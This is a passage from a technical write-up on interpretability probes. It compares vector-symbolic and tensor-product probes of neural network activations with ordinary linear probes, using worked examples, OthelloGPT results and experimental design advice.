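Suppose there are three roles and the linear probes are perfect, giving 1 to the three pairs present and 0 to all others. With 4,096 components, the earlier estimate of crosstalk gives noise of about 0.03 against a signal near 1, so the VSA probe and the linear probes practically always pick the same filler.

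Eight components are few enough to do the calculation by hand and show crosstalk at its worst:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cats} &= (1, 1, -1, 1, -1, -1, 1, -1) \\
\text{dogs} &= (-1, -1, 1, 1, -1, -1, 1, -1) \\
\text{subject} &= (1, -1, 1, 1, 1, -1, -1, -1) \\
\text{object} &= (1, -1, -1, -1, -1, -1, -1, -1)
\end{aligned}$$

Two bound vectors have an overlap of 0.25 if they share a role or a filler, and 0 if they share neither. The middle column shows hypothetical linear probe scores for an activation from "cats chase dogs".

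| Pair | Linear probe | VSA probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cats/subject | 0.60 | 0.775 |
| dogs/subject | 0.40 | 0.725 |
| cats/object | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| dogs/object | 0.70 | 0.875 |

The map's output is (−0.2, 0.2, −0.6, 0, 0, 2, −2, 2), the sum of the four bound vectors weighted by the linear scores. Multiplying it by "subject" and taking the dot product with "cats" gives 6.2, or 0.775 after dividing by 8. The overlaps give the same number: 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.775. Both methods choose cats as the subject, but the margin is 0.20 for the linear probes and 0.05 for the VSA probe. If the linear scores for the subject had been 0.55 and 0.45, the VSA probe would have chosen dogs.

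With thousands of components, crosstalk matters mainly for roles that the activation encodes weakly. For example, an activation might identify the subject and verb with certainty but carry only a faint trace of the object. The linear probe still ranks the right object first, with a score of 0.05 against 0.0125 for each of 76 other nouns. In the VSA probe, the subject and verb add crosstalk that varies between nouns and has a typical size of about 0.022. The highest-scoring wrong noun then typically reaches 0.065 and can outscore the right one. The linear probe can therefore detect information that the VSA probe loses, although a detection threshold of 0.1 would discard that information anyway.

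### Where the equivalence fails

The derivation requires a linear map, squared error, unquantised targets and a fixed codebook. If any of these changes, the equation no longer holds, but some changes hardly affect the answers.

Quantisation is fairly harmless by itself. With two pairs and ties set to −1, each target is half the sum of the pairs, plus half their product, minus a constant. Least squares treats these terms separately, so the map becomes

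$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}(BW + CV) - \text{constant},$$

where the columns of $C$ are the products of two pairs and the rows of $V$ predict which two pairs occur together. The columns of $C$ are nearly orthogonal to those of $B$, so unbinding and cleanup still return the scores in $W$, at half their size and with slightly more crosstalk.

A nonlinear encoder, such as the network with several hidden layers that Bronzini and colleagues use, can find information that no linear probe can. If the network's last layer is linear and the loss is squared error, the last hidden layer takes the place of $H$, and the VSA probe matches an ordinary multilayer probe with one output per pair. Their encoder only approximates this case, because they apply tanh to its output and train it mainly with cross-entropy.

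The choice of loss affects accuracy even when both probes are linear. Most linear probes use a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the right label. Suppose a network stores three equally common fillers at −1, 0 and 1 along a single direction $x$. A linear map trained with squared error gives them the scores $1/3 - x/2$, $1/3$ and $1/3 + x/2$. All three tie at $x = 0$, so the slightest noise along $x$ gives one of the outer fillers the highest score. Cross-entropy can learn the scores $-2x$, $1$ and $2x$, which rank the right filler first at all three points. An ordinary probe could therefore beat a VSA probe trained with squared error just because cross-entropy is better suited to choosing among labels.

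The null model of Bronzini and colleagues shows the effect of their loss. With squared error alone, an encoder without information would output the average target, −0.5 in every component. The constant output that minimises their combined loss is between −0.8 and −1, depending on how the squared-error term is scaled. The null model's outputs averaged −0.88.

The optimiser can also break the equivalence. Plain gradient descent that starts from zero preserves $M = BW$ at every step, so the equivalence holds even if training stops early. Optimisers such as Adam break it because they rescale each weight's updates separately. Choosing a different $\lambda$ for each role's linear probe also breaks it, because the VSA map has a single penalty for all roles.

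If the researcher takes learned vectors from existing word embeddings as the codebook and keeps them fixed, $M = BW$ still holds, but $G$ is no longer close to the identity. For example, if the vectors for cats and dogs have a cosine of 0.6, linear scores of 0.60 and 0.40 become 0.84 and 0.76, before any crosstalk from other roles. If the codebook changes during training, the targets change with it and the derivation no longer applies. Such a probe may still be equivalent to linear probes. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found this in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* for a transformer trained on the board game Othello, when the role vectors were large enough.

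### When keys are content

With fixed roles, $W$ has one row for each combination of role and filler, so three roles and 1,000 fillers give 3,000 linear classifiers. In the analogy experiment, the keys are also words, so each of the about 4.5 million unordered pairs of words in the 2,996-word codebook needs its own classifier.

Most of these classifiers are empty, because a linear map can't learn a pair that never occurs in training. The pair's row of $Z$, and hence of $W$, contains only zeros. When the researcher unbinds the output of a linear VSA probe with Mexico, only values that accompanied Mexico in training can score above the crosstalk. If these are its capital, currency, language and nationality, the probe has four real candidates instead of 2,996, and guessing among them would be right a quarter of the time.

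An ordinary probe for the answer has one classifier for "the answer is peso", which learns from Mexico, Argentina and Chile together, whereas a linear VSA probe with key-value targets has a separate classifier for each country. The ordinary probe therefore needs fewer examples of each pair, but it can't show which key a value belongs to unless another probe reads the key.

A linear VSA probe with fixed roles also can't generalise to new role-filler pairs. If cats occur only as objects in training, the row for cats/subject is zero. The codebook still defines the vector cats ⊙ subject, but the map hasn't learned when to produce it.

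### The same idea in multi-label prediction

Hsu, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Multi-Label Prediction via Compressed Sensing*, derived the same identity for a different purpose: predicting which of thousands of people or objects appear in an image without training a separate predictor for each. They multiplied the vector of labels by a random matrix, trained predictors for the resulting shorter vector, and then reconstructed the labels. Their random matrix corresponds to $B$, and in one version its entries are +1 and −1 up to a scale factor, like those of a MAP codebook.

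If a linear function predicts the labels perfectly, multiplying it by the random matrix gives a perfect linear predictor of the compressed labels. If the linear predictor is imperfect, compression provably increases its error only slightly, and the increase shrinks as the number of components grows. The proof assumes that the matrix's random entries are independent. Bound vectors aren't fully independent, since 3,000 of them may come from only 1,003 random vectors, so the result applies to them only approximately.

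The method depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few labels have a substantial expected value given the input. Hsu and colleagues stress that it isn't enough for each input to have few true labels. In the faint-object example, every sentence has exactly one object, but decoding fails for that role because the activation leaves the probability spread over 77 nouns.

With $k$ active labels out of $P$, the compressed vector needs on the order of $k \log(P/k)$ components. In an experiment with three roles and 1,000 fillers, a VSA probe has more outputs than separate classifiers would, since it predicts 4,096 numbers instead of 3,000 labels. For the 4.5 million possible word pairs, it still predicts only 4,096 numbers, about 1,100 times fewer than the number of labels. If the activation also has 4,096 components, a linear VSA probe has 17 million weights, compared with 18 billion for a separate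 linear classifier for each pair.

Hsu and colleagues also use a better decoder than cleanup, called orthogonal matching pursuit. It picks the label whose vector best matches the output, subtracts that label's estimated contribution, and searches the remainder for the next label. After finding each label, it re-estimates the contributions of all those found so far. A VSA probe could use this decoder to remove much of the crosstalk from strongly encoded pairs before looking for weak ones. Hsu and colleagues' guarantee for the decoder requires overlaps of at most $0.1/k$, or 0.033 for three pairs. The largest overlap among 3,000 random vectors of 4,096 components is about 0.08, so meeting the condition would take roughly 25,000 components. But the guarantee covers the worst case, and cleanup already works well for three clearly encoded pairs.

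*Review of Extreme Multilabel Classification* (2023) lists other ways to reconstruct the labels, including inverse projection matrices, which correspond to the pseudoinverse of $B$ above. *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations* applies the VSA version of this idea to multi-label classification, with an output layer and loss function based on HRR vectors.

### From a tensor product encoder back to linear probes

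Zhang and McCoy go in the other direction. They start from a fitted tensor product encoder, which reconstructs activations from roles and fillers, and compute linear probes from it. Write $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ for the encoder's output matrix and offset, $F$ for the matrix whose rows are the filler vectors, and $u_j$ for the unbinding vector of role $j$. The probe for that role is

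$$W_{\text{probe}} = F\,(u_j^\top \otimes I)\,W_{\text{enc}}^{+}, \qquad b_{\text{probe}} = -W_{\text{probe}}\,b_{\text{enc}}.$$

The formula subtracts the offset from an activation and uses the regularised inverse $W_{\text{enc}}^{+}$ to estimate the tensor product. It then unbinds role $j$ and compares the result with every filler vector. These steps are all linear, so they combine into one matrix. The probes for different roles share everything except $u_j$.

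The table gives the accuracies on test sentences such as "the linguist will see the chef."

| Model | Role | Trained probe | Constructed probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModernBERT | subject | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| | verb | 100% | 98.0% |
| | object | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | subject | 99.8% | 100% |
| | verb | 100% | 99.8% |
| | object | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | subject | 99.9% | 99.7% |
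| | verb | 100% | 100% |
| | object | 99.9% | 98.3% |

Except on ModernBERT, the constructed probes come within two percentage points of the trained ones. They need no further training once the encoder is trained, but the encoder learns from the correct words and roles, so the constructed probes use as much supervision as the trained ones.

Zhang and McCoy suggest that probes for different roles may draw on shared filler representations. The accuracies alone can't establish this, because their encoders are large enough to give each role-filler pair an arbitrary contribution. Their experiment with held-out pairs is better evidence. They fitted encoders to the six recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences, leaving one token-position pair out of training for each position. On sequences that contained at least one of these pairs, substitution accuracy averaged 94%, ranging from 82% for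 one network to 100% for two others. An ordinary linear probe has no positive examples of a held-out pair and can't use examples from other positions instead. Computing probes from these encoders would directly test whether the structure improves decoding, but Zhang and McCoy don't report such a test.

### When reconstruction works and linear probes don't

Linear probes often fail at some positions in recurrent networks with gates, which control how much of the old state the network keeps at each step. Zhang and McCoy trained two common gated types, GRUs and LSTMs, and a simple recurrent network without gates. The table shows how often linear probes identified each input token when the task was to reverse the input. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the trained probe and the second for the constructed one.

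| Network | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 100 / 99 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 98 |
| GRU | 59 / 57 | 86 / 77 | 92 / 85 | 98 / 97 | 100 | 100 |
| LSTM | 66 / 76 | 71 / 63 | 75 / 68 | 87 / 83 | 99 | 100 |

But both gated networks reversed more than 99.9% of the sequences correctly from the encoder's reconstructions, so their nonlinear decoders can extract information that linear probes can't.

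Zhang and McCoy connect this to *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024), which found that small gated networks trained to repeat a sequence stored each position at its own order of magnitude instead of in its own direction. Larger networks used linear codes.

A toy version shows how such a code can be a tensor product representation and still defeat linear probes:

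$$h = f_1 + 0.1\,f_2 + 0.01\,f_3.$$

The role vectors here each have one component, with values 1, 0.1 and 0.01. A reconstruction model can fit this code perfectly. A nonlinear decoder can read it by finding the token with the largest contribution, subtracting that contribution, multiplying the rest by ten and repeating. But any linear function of $h$ responds ten times as strongly to a token in the first position as to the same token in the second, so a linear probe for the second position can't respond to M there without responding more strongly to M in the first. In tensor product terms, the role vectors are linearly dependent, so no exact unbinding vector exists.

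The table partly fits this explanation. A reversing network writes the sixth token first, and that token is the easiest to read. A copying network starts with the first token, which the trained probes read perfectly in both gated networks. The tokens that the decoder needs first may have the largest contributions, but Zhang and McCoy don't measure the contributions' sizes. The networks probably don't use a pure magnitude code, because 59% accuracy is far above the 5% expected from guessing among 20 tokens.

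The results on the LSTM's first token also show that the trained probes aren't a reliable upper limit on linear decoding. The constructed probe, which is also linear, scores ten points higher than the trained one. Five epochs of training may have been too few. The inputs may also have differed, because the encoder models the LSTM's hidden state and cell state together, while Zhang and McCoy mention only the hidden state as the trained probe's input. Ridge regression on identical inputs would give a better estimate of how much information is linearly readable.

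### A fair comparison

Bronzini and colleagues don't compare their probe with an ordinary supervised probe. They say their method is built around VSA principles, so comparing it with non-VSA probes would require "fundamentally different approaches". This isn't convincing, because an ordinary probe can take the same activations as input and the same words as labels.

The VSA probe found the answer in 83% of cases, compared with an average of 54% for direct logit attribution, which applies the model's own output layer to its activations. With sparse autoencoders, the answer was among the concepts linked to the ten most active features in 46% of cases, and to the top hundred in 82%. But the VSA encoder trains on almost 400,000 labelled analogies, while neither alternative trains on any. Its advantage over direct logit attribution could therefore come entirely from supervision, and only a comparison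 with another supervised probe can show whether the VSA targets contribute anything.

A good comparison would include three models:

- linear probes that predict the words directly
- a multilayer network that also predicts the words directly
- the VSA encoder

If the multilayer network beats the linear probes, the nonlinearity helps. Any further gain from the VSA encoder must come from its targets, its loss or its decoding.

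All three should receive the same activations, preprocessed in the same way. Bronzini and colleagues take activations from the second half of the model's layers, group them into five clusters and add up the cluster averages, so the baselines need these sums too. All three should also use the same training, validation and test sets, with the same pairs held out, and get a similar amount of tuning.

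A baseline probe can be given as many parameters as a VSA probe. For Llama 3.1, the VSA encoder has 67 million parameters. Four linear classifiers, one for each word of the analogy, have 49 million weights with 2,996 possible words each. A multilayer network with the encoder's hidden layers and four such outputs would have about 99 million, but narrowing its hidden layers from 4,096 to roughly 3,000 units reduces that to 67 million. For linear VSA maps, raw counts are misleading. A map from 4,096 inputs to 4,096 outputs has 17 million weights, but if the hypothesis contains only 159 role-filler pairs, $M = BW$ gives it no more freedom than 159 linear classifiers. Parameter counts also don't show whether a structured probe has found more than a simple compression of the linear ones, so Lee and colleagues compare theirs with a low-rank approximation of the linear probes.

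The researcher can match the loss by applying softmax and cross-entropy to the VSA probe's cleanup scores, separately for each role. If the bound vectors are linearly independent, a linear VSA probe can then represent exactly the same classifiers as the ordinary probes, and any remaining difference in accuracy comes from regularisation or optimisation. Training both kinds of probe with squared error as well would show how much the choice of loss matters.

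Both probes should also choose from the same candidates. If the linear probe for verbs chooses among five verbs, VSA cleanup for that role should consider only those five. In a key-value experiment, unbinding with Mexico gives the VSA probe the key, which an ordinary answer probe doesn't get. One remedy is to restrict the ordinary probe to values that accompanied Mexico in training. If the VSA probe can return no answer, the ordinary probe needs a similar option, with its threshold chosen on the validation set.

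Finally, the researcher should report accuracy for each role and for the whole structure, counting an input as correct only if every role is right. Average accuracy over roles can be high even when most inputs have at least one role wrong. For the reversing LSTM, the trained linear probes average 83% across the six positions. If their errors were independent, they would recover the whole sequence only about 30% of the time.

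## Random or learned role and filler vectors

An ordinary set of linear probes has one classifier for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object", and a linear map to a random codebook is equivalent. Neither can show whether a network uses the same code for cats in both roles. To test this, the researcher has to train the filler vectors, the role vectors or both, but trained vectors can also adapt to fit a wrong hypothesis.

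### Three designs

Take sentences with 77 possible nouns as subject and the same 77 as object, and an activation of 4,096 numbers.

With a fixed random codebook, as in the Hyperdimensional Probe, training fits only the map, and a linear map is no more flexible here than 154 linear classifiers. Because the codebook treats all nouns as equally unrelated, a good score shows that the activation contains the nouns and their roles, but it does not show how the nouns relate to each other.

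In the next design, the roles are fixed and the fillers are learned. The simplest fixed roles are (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object, which give each role its own map from the activation. Both roles share one table of filler vectors, $F$:

$$\text{scores}_{\text{subj}} = F A_{\text{subj}}\, h, \qquad \text{scores}_{\text{obj}} = F A_{\text{obj}}\, h.$$

If the filler vectors have 20 components, the table has 1,540 numbers and the two maps have 163,840, about a quarter of the 630,784 weights in separate linear probes. High accuracy alone doesn't show that the roles share a code, because each role's classifiers might be compressible on their own. Testing for a shared code requires a comparison with a model that gives each role its own 20-component table, which adds only 1,540 numbers. If the shared table does as well as the separate ones, the nouns have the same arrangement in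 both roles, up to a linear transformation. With 77 components, the shared table could always match the separate ones, because each map could produce any set of classifiers from it.

Learning the role vectors as well adds nothing when there are only two or three roles. Any three linearly independent role vectors are equivalent to (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), because the map can compensate for the change. Learning the role vectors can matter when there are many roles and the vectors have too few dimensions to be linearly independent. Training then determines which roles have similar vectors, whereas the similarities between short random vectors would be random.

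Learned vectors also need a suitable loss. If the researcher trains both the map and its target vectors to minimise the distance between the map's output and the targets, setting everything to zero minimises the loss. Scoring the output against labels avoids this. Reconstructing the network's activations also avoids it, because those activations don't change during training.

Training for reconstruction can also give all roles nearly the same vector, as with the sorting networks, which erases the hypothesis's distinctions between roles. A fixed codebook prevents this because its targets for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" differ, so a map that gives both sentences the same output must get at least one wrong.

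### Linear probes on OthelloGPT

The most detailed study of a probe that learns both role and filler vectors uses the board game Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opponent's discs that they trap. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million game transcripts. The transcripts contain only lists of moves, such as D3 and E3, and never mention a board. OthelloGPT learned to predict the legal next moves almost perfectly, and Li and colleagues found that its activations nevertheless represent the state of the board.

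In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes can read the board if each disc is labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. If a direction in the activation is positive for the current player's discs and negative for the opponent's, then positive means black on black's turns and white on white's turns. To recover the colour, a probe would have to multiply the value along this direction by a sign for whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do.

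The fillers are therefore "empty", "current" and "opponent", which Lee and colleagues call colours. The linear probes have one direction for each combination of square and colour, which makes 64 × 3 = 192 directions. Nothing in the probes connects the direction for "D3 is empty" to the directions for "D4 is empty" or "D3 is current".

### From 192 directions to 67 vectors

Lee and colleagues replace these directions with 64 square vectors, three colour vectors and one linear map $M$. The map turns the activation into a matrix, and a square and a colour together query the matrix:

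$$B = M(h), \qquad \ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B\, f_c.$$

For each square $s$, the probe picks the colour $c$ with the highest score. Training adjusts $M$, the square vectors and the colour vectors together. The table compares this probe with other probes on 512-dimensional activations from layer 7. "Directions" is the maximum number of independent directions the probe can read.

| Probe | Directions | Parameters | Accuracy |
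| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 192 | 98,304 | 99% |
| Tensor product, squares 52, colours 2 | 104 | 56,582 | 99% |
| Rows 8, columns 8, colours 2 | 128 | 65,670 | near perfect |
| Linear, truncated to rank 80 | 80 | 56,320 | 85% |
| Linear, truncated to rank 120 | 120 | 84,480 | 99% |

The tensor product probe has 58% of the linear probe's parameters, but this overstates the saving. Adding a constant to all three scores for a square doesn't change the softmax output, so two directions per square are enough. The linear probe would then have 128 directions and 65,536 parameters, and the tensor product probe would have 14% fewer.

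Colour vectors need more than one component. With only one, each colour's score would be a single number read from the activation, multiplied by that colour's value. The colour with the largest value would win if the number were positive, and the one with the smallest value would win if it were negative, so the colour in the middle could never win.

Two components are enough for any three-way classifier. With 64-component square vectors, the probe can therefore reproduce the linear probes exactly, and its accuracy gives no evidence about shared structure. Lee and colleagues explain this in an appendix and confirm that such a probe learns almost the same directions as independently trained linear probes. They therefore base most of their analysis on square vectors with 52 components.

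With 52 components, the hypothesis constrains the classifiers to some extent, because 64 square vectors in 52 dimensions must satisfy at least 12 independent linear relations. If one square vector is a weighted sum of others, its classifier for each colour must be the same weighted sum of the others' classifiers for that colour. The 99% accuracy shows that the classifiers can satisfy such relations with almost no loss of accuracy. This is evidence of shared structure among squares, but it provides little evidence about a shared colour code, because three colour vectors in two dimensions are only loosely constrained.

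Lee and colleagues test whether the linear probes are simply compressible by truncating the 192 directions with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives the closest matrix of a chosen rank. At rank 80, the truncated probes have about as many parameters as the tensor product probe, but their accuracy is only 85%. They conclude that the tensor product probe captures structure beyond low rank.

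The comparison favours the tensor product probe, though, because it can use 104 directions and the truncated probe only 80. The tensor product probe is also trained directly on the labels, while SVD keeps the largest weights, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter most for accuracy. A linear probe trained on the labels at rank 80 or 104 from the start would be a stronger baseline.

### Rows and columns

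A board is itself structured, so Lee and colleagues also split each square into a row and a column. The map now outputs a three-dimensional array $T$, and the score for row $i$, column $j$ and colour $c$ is

$$\ell_{ij,c} = \langle T,\; u_i \otimes v_j \otimes f_c \rangle.$$

After tests of several sizes, the later experiments used vectors of eight components for rows and columns. At that size, the eight row vectors can be orthogonal to each other, as can the eight column vectors, which gives each square its own part of $T$. The trained row vectors were nearly orthonormal. With orthogonal vectors, the row-column probe is another way of writing the linear probes, so its accuracy is guaranteed to be high if theirs is.

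The probe would be just as accurate on a scrambled board, with the 64 squares assigned to rows and columns at random. To test whether rows and columns matter, a researcher could shorten the row and column vectors to, say, six components and compare the probe's accuracy on the real board and several scrambled ones. If the probe stays accurate on the real board at vector sizes where it loses accuracy on the scrambled ones, the network's encoding must reflect the rows and columns.

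### Editing the board

Lee and colleagues also changed the board in the model's activations. For each of 1,000 test positions, they chose an occupied square and either gave the disc to the other player or emptied the square, provided that this changed the legal moves. With the tensor product probe, the edit replaces one colour vector by another in the binding matrix:

$$\Delta B = r_s\,(f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})^\top.$$

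The pseudoinverse of $M$ then gives the smallest change to the activation that produces $\Delta B$. They added this change, scaled to a chosen strength, at every layer for the last move. With the linear probes, they added the direction for the new colour.

Both kinds of edit brought the number of wrong next-move predictions close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. The model evidently uses the information that the probes read. But the linear directions worked about as well as the tensor product, so the results aren't evidence for one description over the other. The results may also overstate how well the edits work, because Lee and colleagues tried ten strengths for each edit on each test position instead of fixing one in advance.

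### What a single learned vector means

The 52-component square vectors seem to encode the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belong to that square's neighbours on the board, compared with about 11% if the neighbours were random. Reduced to three dimensions, the vectors form a saddle-shaped surface with visible rows and columns.

Lee and colleagues used two baselines to test how much of this geometry could come from the method or from the game. Both used the same kind of probe, which reached 99% accuracy on each baseline's own data. In one, they trained the probe on boards whose squares had random colours. In the other, they kept real boards but replaced the activation with a sum of random vectors, one for each square-colour pair. They then measured how well the row and column distances between two squares predict the cosine between their vectors. The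 $R^2$ was 0.54 for OthelloGPT on real games, 0.24 for the random vectors and 0.03 for the random boards. Some of the geometry therefore comes from real games, in which the colours of nearby squares are presumably correlated, but the network's own encoding seems to add more.

These cosines need care, because training doesn't determine them uniquely. Take any invertible matrices $C$ and $A$ and replace every vector and the binding matrix as follows:

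$$r_s \to C r_s, \qquad f_c \to A f_c, \qquad B \to C^{-\top} B A^{-1}.$$

The changes cancel, so all scores stay the same. The same holds for reconstruction models, where changing $W$ to $W(C \otimes A)^{-1}$ undoes the change in the fillers and roles. In the earlier worked example, cats = (1, 2) and dogs = (3, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. Replacing them with (1, 0) and (0, 1) makes the cosine 0, and adjusting $W$ to match keeps every reconstruction the same. A cosine of 0.71 therefore doesn't by itself show that the network represents cats and dogs as similar.

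Training still ends at one of the equivalent solutions. Lee and colleagues used weight decay, which penalises large weights. Rotating the vectors doesn't change their lengths or cosines, but stretching them generally changes the penalty, so weight decay makes some cosines more likely than others. The baselines therefore matter, because the same procedure gave weaker geometry on other data. A different penalty might still change all three results.

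Some quantities don't depend on this choice at all. One is the set of linear relations among the square vectors. If $R$ is the matrix whose rows are the 64 square vectors and its columns are linearly independent, these relations determine

$$P = R\,(R^\top R)^{-1} R^\top,$$

and replacing $R$ by $RC^\top$ leaves $P$ unchanged. $P$ has an entry for each pair of squares, so a researcher could test whether those entries reflect the board. With 64 independent square vectors, $P$ is the identity matrix and contains no geometry, as it should, because the probe is then only a rewritten set of linear probes.

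Any invertible matrix also preserves parallelograms. If the step from "actor" to "actress" equals the step from "waiter" to "waitress", the two steps remain equal after the transformation, although their length and direction can change.

For reconstruction models, the safest quantities are those in the activation's own coordinates, but even there a single pair's contribution isn't unique. If every sentence has exactly one subject, adding a vector to all subject contributions and subtracting it from the offset $b$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The difference between two subjects' contributions also stays the same. Zhang and McCoy compared such differences with the actual changes in ModernBERT's sentence embeddings when only the subject changes. The predicted and actual changes had an average cosine of 0.94, and any equivalent choice of filler and role vectors would give the same result.

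### Why held-out pairs test sharing

Predictions for role-filler pairs that never occurred in training are also unaffected by a change of coordinates, and they directly test whether the roles share a filler code. For example, if cows appear in the training sentences as objects but never as subjects, the test is whether a probe can recognise a sentence about cows chasing something.

A linear map to a fixed random codebook can't learn to identify cows as the subject if cows are never the subject in the training sentences, because its classifier for cows/subject learns weights of zero. An ordinary probe trained with softmax does even worse, because every training sentence counts cows as a wrong answer.

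Learned filler vectors can carry information from one role to another if they have few enough components. Suppose they have two, and cows appear in the training sentences only as objects. If those sentences place the vector for cows halfway between the vectors for cats and dogs, and cats and dogs as subjects contribute (2, 0, 4) and (0, 2, 2) to an activation, the probe predicts that cows as subjects contribute (1, 1, 3). This is correct if the network arranges nouns the same way in both roles. With three components, the vector for cows could have a component of its own, and no training sentence would show what that component does in the subject role.

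If "cows" remains among the candidate subjects while a decoding probe is being trained, the probe still learns to reject it. The researcher should leave it out of the subject's softmax during training and add it back for the test. Reconstruction avoids this problem because the model is trained only on the pairs that are present.

Othello also has impossible pairs. A game starts with discs on the four centre squares, and an occupied square never becomes empty, so "D4 is empty" has no positive examples. Lee and colleagues found that these four squares were outliers in their visualisation, but the pairs can't serve as a test because no real position contains them.

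### Held-out results

McCoy and colleagues withheld some role-filler pairs, such as the letter C in third place, when fitting their reconstruction models. The networks they studied had seen these pairs, so the experiment tests how the networks represent them, not whether the networks can generalise. A language model has seen most nouns as subjects many times, and it might use a regular code for them without being able to extend that code to a new word.

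They compare the results with a demanding baseline, a reconstruction that conveys which letters are present and correctly places every letter from a familiar pair. If $n$ pairs are new, $n$ letters remain for $n$ empty places, and guessing places them all correctly with probability $1/n!$. This is 100% for one new pair, 50% for two, 17% for three and 4% for four, so only tests with several new pairs can distinguish a shared code from placement by elimination.

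With larger numbers of new pairs, average accuracy was well above this baseline for every combination of small network and task except the standard transformer that interleaves letters. In some cases, accuracy varied a lot between runs. The result also held for the activations on full stops in all seven language models, and for GPT-OSS-20b on every task except arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues also tested artificial codes whose structure they knew, and found that the method generalised to new pairs only when the code combined roles and fillers systematically.

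They found that generalisation improved with $L_{2,1}$ regularisation, a penalty that tends to set whole rows or columns of a matrix to zero. This makes sense because zeroing components effectively shortens the vectors and forces different pairs to share the remaining components.

Zhang and McCoy report an average of 94% for new pairs in recurrent networks, but the individual scores differ considerably. Each of their 5,000 test sequences contains at least one withheld pair.

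| Network and task | Substitution accuracy, familiar pairs | Substitution accuracy, new pairs | $R^2$, new pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple, copying | 100% | 100% | 0.98 |
| LSTM, copying | 100% | 96.3% | 0.99 |
| GRU, copying | 99.9% | 82.3% | 0.90 |
| Simple, reversing | 100% | 100% | 0.82 |
| LSTM, reversing | 99.9% | 94.6% | 0.98 |
| GRU, reversing | 100% | 91.0% | 0.90 |

The 94% average is only slightly above the baseline of McCoy and colleagues, which comes to about 93.5% over the expected mix of sequences if the test sequences were otherwise random. In that case, 88% of the sequences contain only one new pair, and elimination could in principle get all of those right. Only the simple networks clearly beat the baseline. The LSTMs are slightly above it and the GRUs are below it.

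This baseline is generous because it assumes that the network also stores the tokens without their positions and that its decoder can infer which one is missing. If the reconstruction carried no information about a new pair, the decoder would perform at chance among 20 tokens, and all six networks do far better than that. So the encoders learn something about pairs they haven't seen, but the gated networks might learn only which token is present. Reporting the sequences with three or more new pairs separately would settle this.

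In a second experiment, Zhang and McCoy withheld seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects while fitting encoders to three embedding models. The average $R^2$ was 0.97 on sentences with only familiar noun-role pairs and 0.95 on sentences with at least one new pair. The encoders therefore predict much of what a noun contributes in a new role. But they would also do so if each noun contributed the same vector in every role, and a bag of fillers could then generalise just as well. Fitting a bag of fillers to the same training sentences would show how much of the 0.95 depends on roles.

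The vectors in these experiments had 64 components for 20 tokens and 128 for 82 words, so the tokens and words did not have to share dimensions. The encoders could have fitted the training data and still got every new pair wrong. Their success therefore also depends on which of the many possible fits gradient descent tends to find, so it would be worth repeating the test with shorter vectors.

### Choosing a design

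Fixed random vectors are enough if the probe only needs to test which filler is in which role. Learning the filler vectors makes sense if the probe needs to test whether several roles share a code. The role vectors are worth learning too if there are many roles and researchers want to study how they relate to each other, as with the squares of a board.

With a random codebook, the main extra check is to repeat the fit with a few other codebooks. With learned vectors, a result at a single vector length is hard to interpret, so the researcher should start with vectors long enough to reproduce the linear probes and shorten them until accuracy falls. At each length, the researcher can measure what sharing filler vectors across roles adds by comparing the fit with two baselines trained on the same labels: a model with a separate filler table for each role and an ordinary low-rank probe.

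Learned roles also need the control that shuffles role labels separately for each input. A reconstruction model will then tend to give all roles the same vector, and its score shows how much the fillers explain on their own. Testing a finer hypothesis, such as rows and columns, requires scrambling the grid the same way for every input.

Learned vectors also depend on their starting values, so several training runs are necessary. Two runs may give different cosines between the same two fillers and still produce the same model in different coordinates. Comparisons between runs should use their predictions for held-out pairs and quantities, such as $P$, that don't depend on the coordinates.

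## Telling bindings from a bag of fillers

In some datasets, a map can predict the right filler for every role from the bag of fillers alone. A valid test of binding therefore needs the same fillers to occur in different arrangements, so that the bag doesn't determine which filler has which role.

The best guess from the bag alone is the filler that most often occupies the role when exactly those fillers are present. If $b$ is the bag and $f_r$ is the filler of role $r$, this guess has an accuracy of

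$$A_{\text{bag}} = \sum_b P(b)\,\max_f P(f_r = f \mid b).$$

This ceiling is 50% for the subject if there are equal numbers of "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", and 90% if cats are the subject in nine-tenths of such sentences. If the ceiling is 100%, even a perfect score is not evidence of binding.

Anyone who knows that a prompt involves Denmark, krone, Mexico and peso could score 100% on a country-currency analogy, because each country determines its currency. This problem is separate from that of memorised pairs. Even if the language model worked out "peso" and its activation held all four words, a perfect score wouldn't show that the activation joins the peso to Mexico rather than Denmark. To test that, the prompt has to set the pairing. For example, half of the prompts could begin "In this game, Denmark uses the peso and Mexico uses the krone", and the other half could state the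 usual pairing.

Targets that only bundle concepts, such as name + ship + Napoleon, can't test binding on any data, because every arrangement of those concepts has the same target.

Randomly paired names and countries satisfy the condition even if no set of four words recurs, since the other pairing was equally likely. If both arrangements of the same words occur, they belong in the same split. Otherwise, a flexible probe could memorise in training that the answer for cats and dogs is "cats", get the swapped sentence wrong in the test, and score below 50%.

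### What a probe returns for a bag

Suppose an activation holds only a bag of $k$ fillers, and all their arrangements are equally likely. Each filler then has a probability of $1/k$ of being in each role. A linear map trained with squared error outputs these probabilities as weights:

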